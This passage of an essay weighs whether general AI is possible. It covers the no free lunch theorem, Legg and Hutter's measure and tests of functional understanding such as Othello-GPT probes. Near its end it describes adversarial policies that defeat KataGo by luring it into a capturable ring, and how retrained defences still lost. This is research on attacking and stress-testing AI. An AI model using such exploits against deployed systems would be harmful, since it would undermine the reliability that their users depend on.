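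But almost all of these ways of sorting images follow no rule. The only way to describe one is to list the images in each pile, and nobody has any use for it. Sorting pictures of 3s from pictures of 8s is a rare exception. LeCun is therefore right that people miss nearly all the ways of sorting, but this doesn't show that they miss many useful ones. To show that, he needs problems with a useful pattern that people can't find.

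Chess is only a partial example, because people can learn the game, improve at it and recognise that a program plays better. In Morris and colleagues' terms, chess shows a limit on human performance, not on the breadth of what people can learn. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is a better example because people can't do it at a high level however much they practise.

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Hassabis accepts that brains are specialised to some degree, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". These two claims are compatible. But LeCun's side has a mathematical argument that might turn the dispute into one about what can be built.

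### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the no free lunch theorem, as Salatiello did in arguing for modules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe a well-known version that David Wolpert proved in 1996. In this version, every learner that sorts things into two classes has an accuracy of 50% on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible problems.

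For example, someone heats an unknown solid to 40, 60 and 80 degrees and notes whether it has melted at each temperature. With three temperatures and two possible results, there are 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, possible functions from temperature to result. Two learners see the results at 40 and 60 degrees and have to predict the result at 80. The copier predicts the same result as at 60 degrees, and the contrarian predicts the opposite.

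| 40° | 60° | 80° | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | solid | solid | right | wrong |
| solid | solid | melted | wrong | right |
| solid | melted | solid | wrong | right |
| solid | melted | melted | right | wrong |
| melted | solid | solid | right | wrong |
| melted | solid | melted | wrong | right |
| melted | melted | solid | wrong | right |
| melted | melted | melted | right | wrong |

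Each learner is right four times out of eight. A cleverer method wouldn't help, because exactly two functions fit whatever the learner sees at 40 and 60 degrees, and those two differ at 80. For the same reason, the forager couldn't learn anything about the next plant from her tests.

The average is 50% only if all eight functions are equally likely. That would make the three results independent, like three coin tosses, so nobody could use the results at 40 and 60 degrees to predict the one at 80. But a solid that melts at 60 degrees does not normally become solid again at 80. Excluding functions in which heating makes it solid again leaves four: it never melts, or it is first found melted at 40, 60 or 80 degrees. The copier is right about three of these and the contrarian about one, so if the four are equally likely, their average accuracies are 75% and 25%.

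The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner can beat chance only if its inductive bias suits the problems it meets. It doesn't imply that all learners are equally good in the real world, because it gives every possible problem equal weight. That weighting isn't neutral, since it describes a world in which nobody could learn anything from experience.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the real world is very different. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. If all strings of *n* bits are equally likely, the probability that a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most

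2<sup>1−k</sup>.

The chance that a string of random coin tosses can be compressed by at least 21 bits is less than one in a million, however long the string is. Real datasets compress by far more than that, so they are extremely unlikely to have come from the random coin tosses the theorem assumes.

They also tested whether different subjects share enough structure for one learner to use. They turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks' bias toward simple patterns still worked, although the images looked nothing like photographs. GPT-3 also assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

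This is good evidence against the idea that every subject needs its own kind of learner, but weaker evidence that one learner suits everything, because researchers mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that doesn't average over all problems. In this version, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. This applies to people and to any machine, but the task may be one that nobody wants done.

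Goldfeder and colleagues offer a second reading of the theorem, in which a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a separate argument, because the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that each task needs its own share, but someone who speaks French does not have to start from nothing to learn Spanish.

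### Legg and Hutter's measure

Universal intelligence, which Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with the general kind, has an exact definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal one, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.) They turned it into the formula

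Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent. It can be a program or a person, or anything else that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
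- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum (Σ) of its weighted results over every environment in E.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1/1,024. One that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one billionth, so success in the 10-bit environment adds as much to the score as equal success in about a million 30-bit environments. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very basic agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, since the basic agent can learn a little about almost anything.

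The weights do the same job as striking out implausible functions in the melting example. If all environments counted equally, there would be no reason to expect any learner to come out ahead. Legg and Hutter's weights assume that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial

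2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, and then gives 58.

An intelligent choice by this standard can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. He gives you the note each time you answer yes, but when you say yes to the thirteenth, he shoots you. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter think yes was still the intelligent answer, because all the evidence favoured it.

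Not everyone accepts the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that anything could be a universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense unless one set of probabilities over problems is objectively correct. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter show that changing the language changes the complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But a change of 20 bits can alter a weight by a factor of about a million.

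A builder could not use the formula as a test, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly and the score can only be approximated. The agent with the highest possible score, which Legg and Hutter call AIXI, is not computable either. The formula also gives almost no weight to any one complicated job, such as preparing tax returns, even if that is the only job the builder cares about. It is more useful for defining the kind of generality that Hassabis was not claiming. People and current machines can both fall far short of AIXI and still do most of the work that people do.

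### What a universal computer can learn

Hassabis based his own sense of "general" on Turing machines. Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation if it has the right program and enough time and memory. Ordinary computers are universal in this way, apart from their limited memory, and so is the man in Searle's room if he has enough paper.

A computer that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one. A laptop with nothing installed is as universal as one with a chess program, but it can't play chess. Easwaran adds that a universal machine usually runs a program much more slowly than a machine built for it, and that the intelligence may lie in the program. Turing's result therefore shows that builders don't need a new kind of computer for each task, but it doesn't show that a computer can learn those tasks.

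No program can learn every computable pattern, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof based on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. The proof considers any program that watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next bit. An opponent with a copy of the program can run it at every step and then choose a bit to which it gave a probability of 0.5 or less. For example, if the program gives 1 a probability of 0.7, the opponent chooses 0. The program never does better than a coin toss, however long it watches. But the sequence is computable, because the opponent is following a procedure, and another program that used the same procedure would predict every bit.

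Hassabis wrote that a general architecture is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". If he meant that one learning program would eventually succeed on every computable pattern, the proof shows he was wrong. He may have meant only that the architecture could hold a solution to any computable task, if training happened to find one. That is much more plausible, but also true of many systems that nobody would call intelligent.

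This argument does rule out a behaviour in any machine that could be built, but few builders will need that behaviour. The sequence defeats the learner because someone designed it using a copy of that learner, and the weather and French grammar are not produced that way. The exceptions are contests, from rock-paper-scissors to computer security, where an opponent may be able to study the program and do whatever it predicts is least likely.

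### Specialists and general methods

LeCun's side wants builders to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Goldfeder and colleagues define this as a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because nobody could finish testing skills one by one. They also argue that different AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

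Goldfeder and colleagues' practical argument for specialising is that a model has limited capacity and different tasks may compete for it. If training on proteins would raise a weight by 0.3 and training on laundry would lower it by 0.2, training on both would raise it by 0.1, which is too little for proteins and the wrong direction for laundry. Researchers call this interference negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that share structure can help each other. They also argue that broad models which send different inputs to different groups of weights are already specialising internally.

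They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, as language models do. But they want it to predict a compact summary of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel, so that it has a model of the world to plan with.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue against generality, but their goal is a system that could learn to beat people at everything they do, which would easily count as general AI in the broad sense. If the no free lunch theorem made general AI impossible, it would make this system impossible too. They can avoid that result only because useful tasks are a small and structured part of all possible tasks, and Hassabis can make the same argument.

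The measure also needs more detail to be usable. If one system learns to sort parcels from 50 examples in ten hours, and another from 50,000 examples in ten minutes, which one is faster depends on whether examples or time is scarce. A system may also look fast because it has already learned something similar. François Chollet's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider closest to their own, accounts for this by measuring how efficiently a system gains skill relative to its prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

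Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave what looks like the opposite advice. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that the history of AI favours "general methods that leverage computation" over methods that build in what people know about a subject. He named search and learning as the two methods that can use almost unlimited computation, and gave four cases:

- In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess.
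- Go followed the same course about twenty years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing against themselves.
- In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.
- In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. If a team builds in expert knowledge that helps as much as tripling its computation, a rival without that knowledge can match the result on the same budget by waiting a little over three years for prices to fall. The team will also have faster machines by then, but Sutton thinks built-in knowledge tends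 to complicate a method and make it less able to use the extra computation.

His cases are real successes, but he picked them as prominent examples of the lesson and did not count the fields where expert knowledge kept its advantage. The lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, and on having enough data, or a good enough simulator, to make the extra computation useful. His general methods also rely on assumptions. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector to every part of an image. This builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

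Goldfeder and colleagues say they accept the bitter lesson, and they distinguish knowledge of a subject from focus on it. In their view, as computers improve, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. Sutton's own chess example fits this distinction, since the machine that won the match used a general method but could only play chess. AlphaFold, one of Goldfeder and colleagues' main examples, fits less well, because they credit its success partly to an architecture chosen for the task, and Sutton expects that kind of advantage to fade.

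So a team can follow both pieces of advice by training a general learning method on proteins alone. The remaining disagreement is over whether the team should also train it on everything else. Goldfeder and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry will beat a specialist at either. Someone who thinks most subjects share a lot of structure would expect the broader system to do about as well as the specialist, or better. Experimenters can settle this for particular tasks by comparing the two systems when both get the same amount of computation, and the answer may differ between tasks.

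### Whether general AI already exists

A few weeks after LeCun and Hassabis argued over whether people have general intelligence, Chen, Belkin and two other academics published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in Nature. They argued that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They called LeCun's kind of view coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

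Researchers at UC San Diego started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the university, they considered three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that leading models had reached the first two levels. A separate team at the university had found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

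Chen and colleagues answered most objections by asking whether people would pass the same test. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is no worse than one who took one. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Although models do little until someone asks them to, the same would be true of an oracle that answered every question correctly.

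A builder who wants correct answers may not care how long the training took, but would care a lot if the model needed a million examples for every new task. In comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the definition covers almost all human cognitive tasks, but the reply about bodies leaves out those that involve movement. Will Conner, another commenter, objected that Hawking did have a body and pursued goals of his own. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the argument moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

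Tim Maudlin objects that no list of achievements could be enough to show that a system is intelligent. Like Ned Block, he uses the example of a giant table of stored answers to argue that how a system produces its answers matters. He compares judging a machine by its output to judging fruit by its appearance in a shop known to stock convincing fakes. When another commenter asked whether results alone could ever persuade him, he said no. He and Chen and colleagues therefore disagree about what deserves to be called intelligent, but they could all expect the same performance from the next model.

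Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied to the Nature comment, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term originally required flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and cite Legg and Hutter's measure as an example. That measure gives them little support, because it is a scale with no threshold for general AI.

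Their evidence about how models behave is more useful. In one study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models' final ratings often matched the human ones, but where the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. Anyone relying on such a system would have trouble knowing which answers to check. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests they were using clues in the test instead of reasoning about the patient. These models also became unstable after small changes to the questions.

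They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about what models can do, because companies may be slow to adopt a tool that works. They add that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set and check their work. This describes the systems of early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

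Part of this argument is also about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual person, who knows little about most subjects and makes plenty of mistakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want a system that is reliable in new situations and pursues goals by itself. A model could meet the first standard but not the second. The standard can also easily change over time. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

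The factual question is whether models that do well on tests keep doing well when the task changes. Chen and colleagues' argument gives reason to expect that they mostly will, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect many failures after even modest changes. A company deciding whether to let a model handle unfamiliar cases without supervision needs to know which expectation is right, whether or not it calls the model generally intelligent.

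### Whether language models will get there

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further than any of these critics, arguing that general AI is impossible because engineers would have to model systems that mathematics can't adequately model. But developers trained language models without a theory of how people reason, so the argument depends on showing that a machine must contain such a model to do the work.

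LeCun does not think human-level AI is impossible, but he told the podcast that people who expect AGI within a year or two are "completely delusional" and that language models will not lead to it. One of his reasons, which Goldfeder and colleagues repeat from his lectures, is that errors compound from token to token. With a 1% chance of error at each token, a 500-token answer would be entirely correct only about 0.7% of the time.

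The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The second assumption fails for a model that runs its code, reads the error message and fixes the fault. Even Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who are critical of language models, accept reports that models have written correct proofs for some open problems in mathematics. Long correct proofs would be very rare if the calculation applied with an error rate near 1%, though the models may have made several attempts. Errors may still build up on tasks where nothing reveals them, so the argument could hold for those tasks.

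Hassabis is more optimistic than LeCun about when general AI will arrive, but he doesn't think it is already here. At Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Later that year he said it was possible within five years. Legg suggested in December 2025 that a "minimal" form of AGI, able to do many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. These forecasts can be tested only if the forecasters say in advance which tasks a system must do.

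## Whether functional understanding can be measured and predicts performance

Chen and colleagues expect models that do well on tests to cope with most new tasks, while their critics expect many failures. One way to find out who is right is to test for functional understanding, the internal organisation that lets a system use information correctly in varied and new situations. Testers can do this without deciding whether the system has a mind. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) likewise recommends describing models by the concrete tasks they do reliably and not treating fluent writing as evidence of beliefs or desires.

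Researchers have tried to measure functional understanding in at least four ways. They have searched inside a network for a model of the situation it is dealing with, asked language models to apply concepts they can define, tested whether a network applies a learned law to a new task, and put a strong program in positions it rarely encounters.

### A network that tracks an Othello board

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

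Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as a language model, on such lists. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as E3, and the network had to predict the next one. Its training data did not include the rules, a picture of the board or the fact that C4 is next to B4. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games.

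In games it hadn't seen before, the random-game version's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained *probes*, small separate programs that take the network's internal numbers after a move and predict whether a particular square is empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

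The network might still have contained this information without using it. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted its internal numbers until the probe's output showed one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network was using the board, its predictions should now fit the altered position. The researchers counted an error for each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position when compared with the altered board, and the adjustment reduced this to 0.12. The method also worked in positions that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

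The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* raises another doubt, that the probe might have worked out the board itself. The successful probes were nonlinear, so they could do some of the calculation. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's numbers, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained these errors in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black's discs therefore switch between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so a single weighted sum can't identify them throughout a game. Linear probes that instead classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth of the network's eight layers, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*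 (2025). In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that they also learned the layout of the board.

### Where the Othello result stops

The error rate of 0.01% counts only the network's first choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves and found that it rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58, where a program that picked moves at random in those proportions would break the rules about once in 14 tries. They also built a detector that looks for changes in how far the network's internal numbers shift from one move to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% with further processing, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could use this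 signal as a warning, but it would miss many errors.

The version that learned from championship games had a more serious weakness. Its first choice was legal about 95% of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a test that replaced some of each network's chosen moves with other legal ones, which pushed the games off their usual paths. The random-game version continued to play almost perfectly, but the championship version failed immediately. Cao and colleagues add that the championship version would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. It could apparently predict much of expert play from experts' habits, which were little help in games that no expert would play.

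Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) explains that the term in this field means enough internal information to reconstruct the current situation. A robot that plans its actions needs more than this. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but objects to using the phrase "world model" to infer a wider claim about understanding. It discusses the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who cited the Othello work in 2023 as support for the view that "LLMs build world models". A model may also form a representation and not use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that language models may be unable to use such representations in later predictions, and reports that a few worked examples in the prompt can get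 them to do so.

### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use the Othello result as part of a broader theory that understanding consists in grasping connections and has three tiers.

**Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways one thing can appear. Its mechanism is a *feature*, a direction in the space of a network's internal numbers. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote.

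**State-of-the-world understanding** connects features into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. A network can store such a fact in weights that activate a "San Francisco" feature whenever the bridge feature is active. Other facts change from moment to moment, and Beckmann and Queloz's example is the board position that Othello-GPT tracks.

**Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. The clearest case is a small network that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers who examined its weights found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. It scores each possible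 answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* by adding up

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five different values of *k*. The correct answer gets the maximum score of 1 for every *k*. With *k* = 1, the numbers on either side of it score 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. With *k* = 20 they would score only 0.44, but some numbers further away would then score nearly 1. Combining several values of *k* leaves a single clear winner. The network made this change only when training also penalised large weights, which favours compact methods over long lists of memorised cases.

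Large models seldom rely on a single method like this. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, another finds that it ends in 95, and a third finds that it ends in 5. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Othello-GPT also has such a mix, which includes internal units that track how late in the game it is and favour moves common at that stage.

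The mix matters for reliability because a bad mechanism can override a good one. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of an argument, but other circuits that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruits. Someone who found only the logical circuit would overestimate how well the model reasons. The good and bad mechanisms may be partly separable, though. In another study, researchers removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically.

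### Searle's rulebook and learned representations

Chang-Eop Kim thinks findings like these weaken the Chinese Room. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues that the story persuades people by picturing a program in which someone has written every rule in advance and the symbols are related only in the ways the rules state. The man also cannot tell whether a question is about geography or emotions. Kim considers this a fair description of AI in 1980 but a poor one of systems that learn.

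Kim cites Othello-GPT and a study of Llama 2 as evidence against the picture of fixed rules and unrelated symbols. Llama 2 learned from text to represent the coordinates of places and the dates of events, and when researchers altered the internal numbers representing them, its answers about space and time changed. Networks that learn from text also organise concepts in similar ways to networks that learn from images, which Kim takes as indirect evidence that both reflect the structure of the world. A 2026 reanalysis found much less overall similarity after correcting for the size of the networks, although concepts close together in one network still tend to be close together in another.

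The evidence on whether a system can access its own processing is weaker. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a concept such as "telescopes" into a model and checked whether the model reported it. The best model reported it about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. A separate study of 21 open-source models found no sign that a model could report its own linguistic knowledge more accurately than a similar model could from outside.

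Kim proposes replacing the question of whether a system understands with three others: how well its internal states mirror relations in the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. In this scheme, the Chinese Room scores high only on experience, because the man inside is conscious. Language models mirror relations in the world well and have slight access to their internal states, but whether they have experiences is an open question.

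A defender of Searle would answer that the argument never depended on who wrote the rules. The man in the room could do a trained network's arithmetic by hand, as Searle said when the Churchlands raised neural networks. Some of the numbers might mirror a map of the world, but he wouldn't know that, or what any of them stood for. Kim concedes much of this, granting that the formal argument may survive and that a system can track something without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature.

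Kim also seems wrong to give the original rulebook a score near zero for mirroring the world. Searle assumed that the rulebook gives perfect answers, and no list of stored replies could be long enough to do that. A rulebook that worked would have to reflect a great deal about restaurants, hamburgers and customers who leave without paying. Searle's room therefore already had plenty of functional understanding, but he still denied that it understood anything. Kim's scheme is still useful to engineers because it separates functional understanding, which they can investigate, from the kind of understanding Searle cared about.

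### Defining a concept and applying it

Examiners assume that someone who can explain what a haiku is can normally recognise one, so they can test people with a few good questions instead of hundreds. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this assumption holds for language models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

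Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, the average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no classifications wrong, so 0.55 means the models were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

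Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to the models of late 2026. The comparison with people also needs care, because in Wason's selection task most people understand the rule and still turn over the wrong cards. But the study gives a good reason not to accept a correct definition as proof that a model can use the concept, and testers can easily repeat the study on each new model.

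Tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, have had a similar problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews this work. In one standard test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what the character believes is inside. GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests in one study, but its training data had probably included the published versions. On forty newly written tasks, it solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

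The psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the test slightly by describing the bag as transparent, so the person in the story can see the popcorn and has no reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but missed this difference. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies. The altered test had therefore exposed a real weakness, but much of it lay in the model's knowledge of bags rather than its handling of beliefs. Training the model on more stories about mistaken beliefs might have addressed the wrong problem.

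### From orbits to forces

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets travel in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to much else besides. The gravitational force between two bodies is

F = G × m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

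Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained one on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet, so that it could predict that force elsewhere. If the network had learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas the researchers fitted to them were nonsensical and differed between groups of solar systems.

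They developed a general version of this test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*. In Othello, for example, the tester assigns 0 or 1 to each board at random, trains the network on a few of these labels, and looks at how it labels the rest. After repeating this many times, the tester calculates two scores:

- respecting the state = P(same label | same board)
- distinguishing states = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

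The tester needs both scores, because a network that labels everything 1 gets a perfect 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The Othello networks tended to group together different boards that had the same legal next moves. This is compatible with the earlier probes, because a network can represent the whole board and still generalise from the part of it that mattered most in training.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found reasons for the failure on orbits. Vafa's team had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to discover which bins were next to each other. After training on 20 billion tokens, it had only a rough map of space. It could not work out r accurately from such a map, let alone the force. In smaller experiments, the error in the learned map closely followed

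1 − R<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.52 × V<sup>1.33</sup> / D<sup>1.15</sup>,

where V is the number of bins, D is the number of training tokens, and R<sup>2</sup> is 1 for a perfect map. By this formula, a developer who uses ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network ordinary numerical coordinates, so that it didn't have to learn the map. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, so they added noise to the training data to make the network more robust. With these two changes it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. The last change was to let it see only the most recent positions. In Newton's physics, the next position depends on the last two and the force:

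r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (F/m) × Δt<sup>2</sup>.

Here r is the planet's position, m is its mass and Δt is the time between observations. The network had so little of the orbit to fit a curve to that it developed an internal representation of the force.

Modest changes to the network's inductive bias made a large difference, so the 2025 failure was not a fixed limit on this type of network. However, the researchers already knew Newton's law and chose a short memory because it suited that law. The orbits in their main dataset were also simple, with one planet and a fixed sun. A developer working on an unknown law would have to guess which restriction helps, and a language model limited to the last two words would be useless for most purposes.

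### A superhuman Go program that loses to amateurs

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, judging by its results against other strong players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, with access to KataGo's network during training. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the new program.

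A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. A competent human would normally notice the danger, but KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. KataGo probably failed because rings are rare in the games it had played against itself, and its way of judging whether a group is safe worked only for more common shapes.

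KataGo's developers responded by training it on rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks. But newly trained attackers won 91% of their games against the program trained on rings, 81% against the one trained in repeated rounds and 78% against the one with a different network, mostly with new variations on the ring. Later versions of KataGo may do better, but the extra examples had evidently not taught these programs a general rule about which groups are safe.

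An opponent with a copy of a program has a large advantage. The proof that no program can learn every computable pattern depends on such an opponent, so it is unsurprising that somebody could find a weakness in KataGo. But the weakness was surprisingly simple. A person could exploit it, even though no person could otherwise compete with KataGo at Go.

### Whether the tests foretell failures

KataGo's rating missed the weakness because ordinary scores are averages. A system's average success is the sum, over all situations, of

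(how often the situation comes up) × (how often the system succeeds in it).

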